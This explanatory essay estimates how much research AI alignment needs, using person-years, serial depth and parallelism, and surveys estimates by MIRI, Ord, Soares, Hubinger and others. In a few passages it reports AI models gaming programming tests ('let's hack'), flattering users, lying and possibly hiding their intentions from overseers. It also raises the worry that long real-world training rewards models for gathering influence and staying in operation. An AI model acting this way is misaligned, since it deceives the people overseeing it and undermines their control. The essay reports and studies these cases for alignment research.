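# How much research AI alignment might need, and how far it can be done in parallel

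## What is being estimated, and in what units

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Some of the work is engineering on existing models, and some is closer to philosophy and mathematics, such as working out what it would mean for a machine to have a goal or accept correction. People who expect AI to overtake human abilities have a practical reason to ask how much of this work remains and whether a larger field would finish it sooner. The answers affect how fast AI development can safely go and what additional funding can achieve.

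"Alignment" has no settled meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev drafted with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It warns that other definitions in the literature are incompatible with one another. Most current research deals only with behaviour, because scientists don't yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have.

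Two of the document's examples show the everyday form of the problem, in which developers reward something slightly different from what they want. A chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to pander to each user's opinions. A system doing programming tasks found ways to pass the scoring tests without solving the problems, and wrote "let's hack" along the way.

A person who reads the code can catch that sort of failure, but this gets harder when the system's plans are beyond what people can check. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) were worried about that harder case in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on the problem early. They used "aligned" only for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argued that achieving this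 requires building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals that are in fact beneficial, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Any estimate of the remaining work depends on the target. Stopping chatbots from flattering users would be real progress towards AI that behaves as intended, but might be almost no progress towards the 2014 target.

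### Philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering

There is reason to expect alignment to involve philosophy, even though it looks like a software problem, because questions that are now technical can begin as philosophical ones. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) uses causation as an example. For centuries philosophers disagreed about how anyone could learn what causes what. Some thought it took an experiment, and some thought it impossible. Others made the ideas involved, such as probability and correlation, more precise. Then in the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that causes can sometimes be inferred from data without an experiment. They used probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, with probabilities attached.

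For example, suppose a lawn gets wet from rain or from a sprinkler on a random timer. Over all days, rain and sprinkling are unrelated. Among the days when the lawn is wet, though, they are related, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have run. Barring coincidences in the numbers, that pattern fits causal arrows from rain and sprinkler to the wet lawn and rules out arrows in the other direction. Once researchers had expressed the rules for such inferences mathematically, engineers could write software that applies them to a data set in seconds.

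MIRI thought that each part of "Friendly AI", its name at the time for what people now call alignment, was somewhere on a path from loose wishes to mathematics to working programs. The wishes were that a powerful AI should be benevolent, stay that way while rewriting its own algorithms, and leave room for moral progress. A few parts had become mathematics. One was Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, roughly that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. Researchers had mostly formalised it and partly turned it into working programs. This kind of work is called foundational research, the philosophical and mathematical part of alignment that aims to find the right concepts and theory before engineering can start.

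MIRI's more contentious claim in the essay is that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. Its example is Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for predicting any sequence of observations by considering every computer program that could have produced it and giving more weight to the shorter ones. Some sophisticated thinkers took this for a complete theory of learning from experience, but it has gaps. For example, Soares and Fallenstein point out that the rule treats the predictor as outside the world it predicts, whereas a real AI is a physical part of that world. Problems that look solved but aren't make it harder to count how many remain.

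The history of causation was also less tidy than MIRI's essay suggests. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong pointed out that the biologist Sewall Wright had already formalised and solved the philosophers' problem for the linear case. By that account, one man did the work of both the mathematician and the engineer, well before Pearl. If this is typical, the stages can overlap, and foundational research delays engineering less than the three-step picture implies.

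Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often come before theory, but they claim that theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people, because testing covers only the situations that the testers thought of. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search algorithm, set to design an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have shown this.

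They use chess to illustrate what theory supplies. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from a given position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a search through the branching tree of possible moves. The full search is far too large to run, but without the idea of it nobody could explain why a practical shortcut should work.

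People disagree about how much of alignment needs this treatment. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the AI company Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that success may take a lot of "conceptual research", meaning research that experiments and formal methods can't easily check. He treats philosophy as a narrower category within this research, and thinks it matters because an AI will have to extend human concepts to new cases. His main example is "manipulation". A superintelligent adviser could influence people in ways that existing ideas about manipulation don't cover, and people might be unable to judge the result.

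But Carlsmith rejects the stronger view that researchers must settle ethics, consciousness and decision theory before anyone can build a safe system. He argues that an AI's concepts need to hold up only under the pressure that particular system will put on them. Recognising that it is unacceptable for an AI to lie about its motives or kill people takes no sophisticated philosophy. He would start with systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to help with the subtler questions. Someone who agrees with him will estimate much less foundational work than a reader of the 2013 essay might expect. Even Soares and Fallenstein left some of the work to early smarter-than-human systems, provided that people had reason to trust the results.

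### Bungalows and towers

The usual unit for a job of uncertain size is the person-year, one researcher working full time for a year. The total effort, W, is the number of person-years a task needs. The serial depth, D, is the number of calendar years taken by the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, however many people are available.

An example from construction shows why one number isn't enough. Suppose a firm has one contract to build twelve bungalows and another to build a twelve-storey tower. Each bungalow or storey takes four builders three months, which is one person-year, and a fifth builder wouldn't speed up the work. W is therefore 12 person-years for each contract. Separate crews can build the bungalows at the same time, so D is three months. Each storey of the tower has to be built before the next can begin, so D is twelve times three months, or three years.

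| Builders available | Twelve bungalows | Twelve-storey tower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 years | 6 years |
| 4 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 8 | 18 months | 3 years |
| 48 | 3 months | 3 years |

With N people, the calendar time for each contract is at least W/N or D, whichever is larger. Dividing W by D gives the number of people beyond which hiring can't help, which is 48 for the bungalows and 4 for the tower.

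The top rows of the table matter for interpreting the history of science. A firm with four builders or fewer could put up both projects and never learn that they differ. Causation took philosophers centuries, and 114 years passed between Poe's writing on machine chess and Shannon's. But few people worked on causation at any one time, and hardly anyone worked on machine chess before there were electronic computers. A long wait under those conditions may only mean that N was small, so it is weak evidence that D was large. Analogies between alignment and old scientific problems are weak for the same reason.

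The skyscraper and the term serial depth come from a 2014 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, written for the Global Priorities Project, on when work on existential risks does the most good. He argued that if avoiding a risk takes a lot of new and deep research, the chain of stages might be long enough to justify an early start, because adding people later would bring diminishing returns. He said he was least certain of this factor. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, and people who start decades early may work on the wrong problem.

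D is harder to estimate for research than for building. An architect knows in advance how many storeys a building will have, but a researcher learns how many steps are needed only by working through them, and may discover that a step everyone thought was finished needs more work, as with Solomonoff induction. Researchers may also have to wait for work outside the field. Soares and Fallenstein thought that most of the work of aligning real smarter-than-human systems would be difficult or impossible to begin without working designs for such systems.

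Duplicated effort is work that repeats what another group has done or is doing and adds little to it. For example, two contractors who never talk may each survey the same plot and draw up the same plans. If a quarter of all hours go to such repeats, sixteen builders do the work of twelve, and the bungalows take a year instead of nine months. The tower still takes three years as long as one full crew is always working on the next storey, because most of the sixteen had nothing useful to do there anyway, but the repeats waste money there too. A second survey that catches a mistake in the first is not duplicated effort, because it adds something worth paying for.

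Person-years also have a weakness, because they count a newcomer's year as equal to a year from someone like Claude Shannon. An early model by Ozzie Gooen and Justin Shovelain, *FAI research constraints and AGI side effects*, avoided this problem by counting abstract units of research significance instead of effort. A reader objected that the model left out serial advances, and therefore the diminishing returns from adding researchers in a given year. The reply was that the model deliberately excluded effort, and that including it would require further assumptions. That is a fair defence, but without those assumptions nobody can convert units of significance into a date or a budget, as they can with person-years, crude as those are.

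### Three unknowns

How much work alignment needs, and whether more people would speed it up, depends on W, D and how much of people's effort duplicates other people's work. These three can vary independently. A task of 10,000 person-years with a serial depth of three years would need a lot of hiring, while one of 200 person-years with a serial depth of thirty years would mostly need time.

No one has measured W for alignment. Measuring the total effort of a task directly means finishing it and adding up the hours worked, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still describes the alignment of superintelligence as an unsolved research problem. It is also hard to work out what fraction is done and scale up. The same paper argues that researchers can't directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned, so they have to measure proxies, such as its results on honesty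 tests, and judge how far those results bear on whether it is aligned. There may also be little finished work to scale up from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt to the most advanced AI development, calls the alignment field nascent and its progress so far small.

Informed people disagree about even roughly how difficult alignment is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports little scientific consensus on the question, and quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI broadly safe could be anything "from very easy to impossible". If it is impossible, no value of W would be enough. The published figures for total effort are therefore either judgements or numbers chosen to illustrate an argument, such as the 1,000 person-years in a toy model by Nate Soares.

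## How large the task might be

Gooen and Shovelain's 2015 model, *FAI research constraints and AGI side effects*, is an early attempt to put the size of the task into equations. It describes a race between two research programmes. The world needs a further G units of research before somebody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do every intellectual task a human can. It needs a further F units before somebody can build a friendly one, with values that people would favour. If the world reaches G before F, the first AGI is unfriendly. Gooen and Shovelain called the quotient of the two amounts the friendliness ratio:

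f = F / G

In this model, alignment research can do harm because it can teach people how to build AGI. A project's leakage ratio, ℓ, is the amount of general AI research it gives away per unit of friendly research. The project helps only if ℓ is below 1/f. In the model's worked example, F is 2,000 and G is 200, so f is 10 and ℓ must be below 0.1. A mathematics paper with a leakage ratio of 0.09 is just worth publishing, but a rat simulation with a ratio of 0.17 isn't.

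They then asked what it would take for one organisation to win the race. Suppose it produces a units of friendly research a year, everyone else produces b units of general research a year, and nobody else does any friendly research worth counting. The organisation finishes in F/a years. Everyone else, helped by its leaks, reaches AGI in G/(b + ℓa) years. The organisation comes first only if

a > f·b / (1 − f·ℓ)

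If f is 10 and nothing leaks, it has to produce ten times as much research as the rest of the world produces on AGI. With a leakage ratio of 0.05, it has to produce twenty times as much, and at 0.1 no amount is enough.

These equations assume a value for f, though, and don't help to estimate it. Gooen and Shovelain wrote that they wanted to establish the models and leave the inputs for later research, so the figure of 2,000 is an illustration, not a forecast. The alarming results all depend on f being well above 1, a view Gooen and Shovelain took from earlier writing on the subject.

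A comment below their post gives a figure that does convert into person-years. The commenter thought that friendly AI might be a smaller job than AGI, because researchers might be able to reduce the first problem to the second, which means showing that anyone who could solve the second could use the solution to solve the first. For example, somebody might find a design that would be safe given good enough reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the rest would then be ordinary AI research. The commenter wrote that nobody had done enough work to rule out that 20 highly competent mathematician-philosophers could find such a reduction in 20 years, which would be 400 person-years.

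That makes 400 person-years, which covers only one step of the task and leaves out the work of building whatever AI the reduction calls for. It is also only a claim about what people had failed to rule out. The same commenter described a pessimistic case, in which the reduction is much harder than AGI itself, but thought it not too likely.

### Steam engines, moon landings and P vs NP

More recent discussions often use a scale from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, who graphed different people's views on how hard it will be to align superintelligent AI. The scale runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo and P vs NP to impossible. P vs NP is the unsolved question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

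Readers disagree about what Olah's scale measures. In the comments on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay on the scale, one reader took it to be quantitative, so that person-hours could crudely replace the labels. On this reading, making AI safe in a steam-engine world would take about as much effort as building the steam engine did, whatever form the work took. Another reader thought the labels describe methods, and that in the easier worlds something like today's training and testing keeps working all the way to superintelligence. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which divides the scale into finer steps, treats it as a spectrum of scenarios, with research improving the odds by dealing with more and more of them.

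Reading the labels as person-hours works poorly at the hard end, because the estimates for P vs NP are far lower than the estimate for Apollo. In early 2026 a writer on LessWrong estimated the work behind the labels, with AI models producing most of the figures. Steam-engine safety took an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and Apollo, including the rocketry that led up to it, took about 3.5 million. P vs NP has taken an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 person-years so far and would take perhaps 6,000 to 60,000 in total, based on what the writer called a very arbitrary guess about how much of the work is done.

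P vs NP, which Olah puts above Apollo on the scale, may need less than a fiftieth of Apollo's effort. The writer's explanation was that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how little extra money and people would help. The scale therefore mixes total effort with serial depth. Total effort rises greatly from the steam engine to Apollo, but from Apollo to P vs NP it falls and serial depth presumably rises. Someone who says that alignment is "as hard as P vs NP" may therefore be saying very little about how many person-years it needs.

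These numbers are rough. The steam figure covers only safety work, but the Apollo figure covers everything, because the writer found it too hard to separate safety from the rest of rocketry. The steam estimate also looks inconsistent, because it includes 500 to 1,500 boiler inspectors working for 45 years. That is 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, more than the estimate for the whole job. Either most of those inspectors worked only part-time on safety, or the total is too low.

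### The guess that 10 to 20% is done

The same post contains the most explicit published basis for estimating the whole of W. The writer began with the work done since 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published an early document on friendly AI. Several AI models separately estimated this work from a published count of full-time safety researchers, adding part-time researchers. Their estimates ranged from 3,500 to 26,000 person-years. Models from two companies gave ranges that hardly overlapped, and the writer found no clear reason for it. The writer kept the lowest and highest figures and added a little for the theory of how neural networks learn, which gave a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. Even the low end is more than three times the 1,000 person-years in Soares's illustration.

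Next, the writer looked up when steam-engine safety and rocketry had absorbed the same amount of work, and how far they had got.

| Person-years spent | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870, with the outline of a solution visible | About 1945, when V-2 rockets had hit London |
| 10,000 | 1880 to 1890, close to done | About 1950, after American tests of captured V-2s |
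| 27,000 | 1895 or later, nearly or completely done | About 1954, with a moon landing apparently decades away |

The writer thought alignment was less finished than steam-engine safety had been at the same stage, and somewhat further along than rocketry. That is plausible, but it leaves open any size between that of steam-engine safety and that of Apollo. Ten thousand person-years would be between a third and two-thirds of the work if alignment were the size of steam-engine safety, but only about 0.3% if it were the size of Apollo.

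The writer admits that the 10% figure is a gut feeling. It rises to perhaps 20% without the painstaking, detailed work that resembles boiler inspection. The post doesn't give a total, but if 10,000 person-years are 10% of the job, the whole job is 100,000. The wider range of 3,600 to 27,000 gives a total of 36,000 to 270,000. Without the detailed work, the total is around 50,000, which is probably a little high because it treats all the work so far as conceptual.

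The gut feeling is based on a long review of the dangers that Yudkowsky listed in 2022, some of which no longer seemed to apply. For example, people once worried that programmers would have to write out human values in code, which looked hopeless because the values are so complicated. But language models pick up a detailed knowledge of those values from ordinary text. The reviewer considered this problem gone, though getting a model to care about the values is a separate matter. A review like this can show progress, but it can't show what fraction of the work remains unless the list was complete and somebody knows how much work each item needs.

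A reader of the post objected that a person-year in the 2020s achieves more than one in the nineteenth century. The writer replied that the 10% was based mostly on alignment's own progress over the last five years or so, which already reflects modern productivity. This answers the objection for the division, but not for the comparison with steam and rockets, which treats a Victorian engineer's year as equal to a year's work by someone with a computer. Correcting for that would make alignment look harder, because it has had more effective effort than the raw count of person-years indicates and still isn't finished.

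The method also assumes that the work so far is part of the solution. Some people who put alignment near P vs NP in difficulty think it needs an idea nobody has had yet, and that much of the existing work was exploration at best. On their view, the fraction done could be close to zero, and dividing by it wouldn't give a useful estimate. The writer was sceptical of this view, since safety in most fields comes from adding layers of precautions and patching holes, but couldn't rule it out.

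### How the goal sets the size

These totals assume that people agree on where the finishing line is, and they don't. Wei Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) puts it very far away. Dai argues that a good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard, and he lists five ways in which this might happen:

1. People solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers.
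2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program in that understanding.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulations of humans to do it.
4. Everyone agrees to halt technology after AI arrives but before space colonisation, and people spend thousands or millions of years thinking.
5. AIs accept correction from their users, and enough of those users care about philosophy to get it right eventually, without a disaster in the meantime.

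Dai thinks that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses make it hard to get through any of these without something going wrong. In the discussion below the post, he added that the philosophy would fairly likely take at least a hundred years. He offered that as an aside and didn't say how many people would be doing the work, so his remark doesn't give a value of W.

One commenter asked whether the philosophy has to be right or only good enough, since producing the best possible future might be extremely hard while avoiding a bad one might be fairly easy. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of this, but he didn't want to rely on luck when trying to reduce existential risk. Another commenter pointed to quantum electrodynamics, which physicists made their most precise theory even though, in the commenter's view, it is still mathematically inconsistent. Alignment might likewise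 get adequate results from a flawed theory.

People at the other extreme aim only to make the first systems safe enough to help with the rest of the work. Carlsmith's position, described earlier, is one example. Another is the plan discussed in AXRP's *24 – Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview about a new team at OpenAI. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and giving it the remaining problems.

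A plan like that reduces the human part of the task but leaves the total about the same, because somebody or something still has to do the philosophy. Dai worried that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, partly because there is more money in technology, and that people who understand little about good philosophical reasoning would struggle to fix this. His critic thought that AI and its overseers could work on philosophical reasoning together. The two sides can agree about how hard the philosophy is and still disagree widely about how much of it people must do before building powerful AI. The 400 person-years for a reduction and Dai's century don't contradict each other either, because they are answers to different questions.

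### What today's models reveal about the rest

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argued in November 2025 that alignment may well still be an Apollo-sized task, though he considers most current language models pretty well aligned. If alignment only required training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he would rate its difficulty as trivial or steam engine and expect to succeed.

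He worries that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but overseers lose this check once a system is smarter than they are. Misbehaving models have also been easy to catch because they tend to write down their bad intentions, but later models may hide them better. He worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, which companies had hardly begun. Training a model to run a business for profit over a long period rewards it for gathering resources and influence and for staying in operation.

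If Hubinger is right, well-behaved models are weak evidence about W, because people would see them whether the whole task is easy or becomes hard later. However, he had lowered his probability that training on text alone would produce a model with bad goals of its own from 5–10% to 1–5%, and he was somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs NP. In his argument, "Apollo" is a possibility that the evidence leaves open. He didn't forecast it or estimate the person-years it would take.

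Other researchers think the evidence already justifies more optimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

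Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it. Each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so an aligned model can help to supervise its successor. But he also said that if everyone quit now "we'd be in terrible shape". On this view, developers would have to keep working on alignment with each new model, as an airline has to keep maintaining its planes, but there wouldn't be a large unsolved problem that needed thousands of extra researchers.

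Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, is somewhere between the two. He argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable, despite worrying behaviour in the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. One of them often cheated on programming tests and another lied a lot. But he told *Transformer* that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human level.

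Another reason to doubt that W is fixed comes from *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which claims that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If so, a developer could make progress every year and still fall further behind what safety requires. W also depends on the acceptable level of risk. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, told an interviewer that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Someone who would accept Dalrymple's 5% and someone who wants Russell's standard will give very different estimates of W for the same technology.

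### Years without a second attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that asking for a number of years misses the main difficulty. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that humanity could probably align artificial superintelligence (ASI) without much trouble if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. They think people would very likely settle on the wrong theory if they had three hundred years but no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

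They give the example of astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun goes round the Earth and gave up this view only after Galileo's telescope showed moons going round Jupiter. In alignment, the observation that refutes a wrong theory might be a superintelligence killing everyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that each serious theory of alignment has a one-in-five chance of being right, and that nobody can tell which are right without trying them. Researchers would need five attempts on average if they could retry without limit. If they get only one attempt, they have a 20% chance of success, and another century of work helps only if it improves the theory they choose to try. In that case, there may be no W large enough to make success likely.

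*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* applies the same reasoning to an easy case. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. People had seventy years of experience with pumps by then, but hadn't learned from it that a vehicle needs brakes. Cugnot allegedly drove his into a wall, though the inventor of a steam vehicle could recover from that mistake.

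Garriga-Alonso and Leike would answer that developers get retries, because they release one model after another and correct the faults they find. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that people learn from weaker models, but the two sides disagree about whether lessons from a model that can't escape human control still hold for one that can. A commenter on the steam-engine essay fairly objected that although a new problem could appear at any step of a gradual process, that doesn't make one likely at every step, particularly after several steps without a disaster. The answer depends a lot on how quickly AI capabilities jump from one model to the next, which an estimate of total effort in person-years leaves out.

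### How long mathematical problems stay open

If alignment contains problems like P vs NP, the history of mathematical conjectures gives some indication of how long they might take to solve. In 2014, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports the results after a 2020 update.

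Averaging only the solved conjectures would make the waits look too short, so the group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator. It calculates, for each age, what share of the conjectures still open at that age were solved then. A conjecture that has been open for 80 years counts as 80 years of evidence, even though nobody knows when it will be solved. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, an open conjecture of any age has about a 6% chance of being solved in the next ten years and a 26% chance in the next fifty. If alignment needed three such results, and they were solved independently, the chance of having all three within fifty years would be under 2%.

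An older study, Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), got shorter times from a similar source. It used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list, of which mathematicians had settled 60, and fitted a rate of 0.01 a year. That rate means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. The half-life is the figure to compare with the AI Impacts estimate.

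They also gave P vs NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024, but it wasn't. The figure matches the chance of a problem posed in 1971 being solved within 53 years, at 1% a year. But P vs NP was still open when they wrote in 2012, and the same rate gives only about an 11% chance of a solution in the remaining twelve years.

Hisano and Sornette themselves doubted that the data support a meaningful conclusion. Several differently shaped curves fitted about as well as the exponential. The number of mathematicians also grew enormously over the period, and the number of new conjectures tripled about every 55 years. Converting the half-life into person-years requires knowing how many people worked on each problem.

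Famous conjectures are also a biased sample. A conjecture proved within five years rarely becomes famous, so the lists leave out many of the quick successes and make mathematics look slower than it is. Bergal points out that people may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would bias the sample in the opposite direction.

Selection bias is probably worse for philosophy. When a philosophical question gets a precise answer, people often stop calling it philosophy. Much of what philosophers once asked about causation now belongs to statistics and computer science, as in Pearl's work. The questions still open after two thousand years are the ones that were hard to answer precisely, so they are weak evidence of how long a new question will take. On the other hand, a conjecture is already an exact statement, and parts of alignment don't have one yet. A study that counts time only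 from when someone states the conjecture leaves out the time it took to find the right statement.

Past research times may also be a poor guide now that AI can do some of the work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models, with varying levels of autonomy, solved over half of the First Proof problems, a set of research questions that mathematicians had put to them. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT 5.6 Pro then solved on its first attempt. AI could shorten the work on any part of alignment that researchers can state as a theorem, but it helps less where answers are harder to check.

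Only some of the estimates can be converted into person-years. An asterisk in the table marks a figure that the original author didn't state but that can be calculated from the numbers given.

| Estimate | What it counts | Person-years | Meant as a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FAI research constraints and AGI side effects* | Research still needed for friendly AI | No conversion | No, an illustrative input |
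| Comment below that post | One reduction step | 400* | No, a possibility not ruled out |
| LessWrong post, early 2026 | Alignment work done since 2001 | 3,600 to 27,000 | No, a rough count of past work |
| The same, if 10% is done | The whole task | 36,000 to 270,000* | A gut feeling about the fraction |
| The same, if 20% is done | The task without detailed safety work | 18,000 to 135,000* | A gut feeling about the fraction |
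| Steam-engine safety | A finished project, for comparison | 15,000 to 30,000 | No |
| Apollo and earlier rocketry | A finished project, for comparison | About 3.5 million | No |
| P vs NP | An unfinished project, for comparison | 6,000 to 60,000 | A very arbitrary guess |
| Hubinger's "Apollo" | Alignment of superintelligent AI | No conversion | No, a possibility not ruled out |
| *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* | Philosophy needed for a good long-term future | No conversion (at least 100 calendar years) | A tentative one, made in passing |
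| Yudkowsky and Soares | Alignment of superintelligence with unlimited retries | No conversion (100 calendar years) | No, a hypothetical |

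## Work that has to be done in sequence

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought friendly AI would probably have a better chance if the world's economy grew more slowly. Friendly AI seemed to him to be a mathematical problem that needed a long series of insights, many of which depended on earlier ones. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to cobble together from pieces that separate teams could work on at the same time, and he thought brute computing power would help it more. He therefore expected economic growth, which puts more researchers and computers to work on both, to speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. He preferred a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035.

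He imagined a world that had made the economic progress of 1913 to 2013 in ten fewer years. It would have the same wealth and technology, but people would have had less time to think. He wasn't claiming that poverty makes people wiser.

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, objected in the comments that the argument depends on five claims. The first is that the kind of AI people build will determine the future more than anything else, and the second is that they will build it fairly soon. The third is that the outcome depends on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable, and the fourth is that the main obstacle to that theory is how much of the work must be done in sequence. The fifth is that a small boost to the economy noticeably changes how many people work on AI in parallel. He gave each claim at most a 50% chance of being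 true, and gave less than a 1% chance that all five are true.

Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough parts. He dismissed the claim about timing as irrelevant and merged two others into one, which he called the main weak point. The merged claim was that friendly AI involves problems that need a lot of insight and are hard to work on in parallel, compared with all the cobbled-together designs that might produce an unfriendly AI. He gave it odds of 2:1 to 4:1 (67% to 80%). He put the remaining two claims at 5:1 to 10:1 and at 10:1 or better. Multiplying the three probabilities, with the last at exactly 10:1, gives about 50% to 66%. The two men's estimates for the same argument differed by a factor of at least fifty, which shows how little evidence they had.

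Christiano also objected to the logic itself, using a comparison with dams. Engineers should understand a dam before they build it, but nobody concludes that hiring more engineers makes them less likely to do so. The comparison works for a single firm with one plan, but less well for rivals who each build as soon as they can, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of MIT, Google and Goldman Sachs all working on AGI.

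Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect on sequential work. If the population stays about the same, each person produces more in a richer economy. A researcher then achieves more before a beginner takes over, so one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have shared. Her examples were robotic cars and more efficient coffee lids, which leave researchers more time for other things.

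Suppose a researcher has fifty hours a week and spends twenty of them on travel and errands. If new technology saves five of those hours, thinking time rises from thirty hours to thirty-five, and a chain of insights that would have taken 25 years takes a little over 21. The people building unfriendly AI save five hours too, so the saving doesn't change which project finishes first unless friendly AI depends more on long careers, as Grace thought. Her argument also doesn't address Yudkowsky's point about computing power.

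Another reader suspected that progress in computer chips was more sequential than progress in friendly AI. Chip research already had plenty of money in 2013 and friendly AI research had very little, so a richer world might have helped friendly AI more, provided some of the new money reached it.

### Four chains of 25 years

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave a numerical example of the idea in 2022. He was responding to researchers who argue that their work is justified, even though it speeds up AI, because it advances alignment more. He supposed that aligning an AGI would take 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 could be divided into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 would form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people could not shorten a chain.

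The four chains can run side by side, so W is 1,000 person-years and D is 25 years. W divided by D is 40, and 40 people can finish in 25 years if four of them follow the chains and each of the other 36 does five short pieces in a row.

If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare. But if some of their research also helps AI in general, and AGI arrives two years sooner, the four chains and the 36 short pieces under way each still have a year to go. The researchers have done 960 of the 1,000 person-years and don't have an aligned AGI. Even if they hadn't needed to do any of the 900 person-years of divisible work, the chains would still have been a year short.

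Soares invented these numbers and said his real picture was more complex. He thought a more realistic way to get the 900 person-years was for 1,800 people to work for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. In that case, 900 of the 18,000 person-years worked, or 5%, would be useful. If the same rate applied to the 3,600 to 27,000 person-years that alignment may have absorbed since 2001, 180 to 1,350 of them would have been useful.

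One reader asked whether building AGI also requires long chains of work that must be done in sequence. If it does, research brings AGI much closer only by advancing those chains, so alignment researchers who help with the parts of AI development that can be done in parallel do less harm. The reader guessed that Soares thought few such chains were left, as would be the case if developers could reach AGI with something like current methods and no fundamentally new insight.

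### What 6,000 researchers gain over 600

Limits like these apply to any task with a known W and D. Let n researchers share the task, and let each step be one person's work. Then the finishing time T obeys

max(D, W/n) ≤ T ≤ D + (W − D)/n

The lower limit is the same as in the example of the bungalows and the tower. The upper limit holds as long as nobody repeats a step or sits idle while there is a step they could start.

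We can see why by dividing the days into those when all n people are busy and those when somebody is idle. If somebody is idle, people must already be working on every step that is ready, including the next step of the longest remaining chain. Each such day shortens that chain by a day, so these days can total at most D years. At least one person is working on each of them, so if they total D years, at most W − D person-years of work are left for the days when everyone is busy. Together, n people can finish that work in (W − D)/n years. With fewer idle days, the total time is smaller.

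For Soares's values, W = 1,000 and D = 25, the limits are as follows.

| Researchers | Earliest possible finish | Latest finish without needless idling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 122.5 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 49.4 years |
| 600 | 25 years | 26.6 years |
| 6,000 | 25 years | 25.2 years |

Going from 600 people to 6,000 saves at most 1.6 years. Shortening the chain of sequential work would save far more time. If D were five years and W stayed the same, 600 people would finish in less than seven years.

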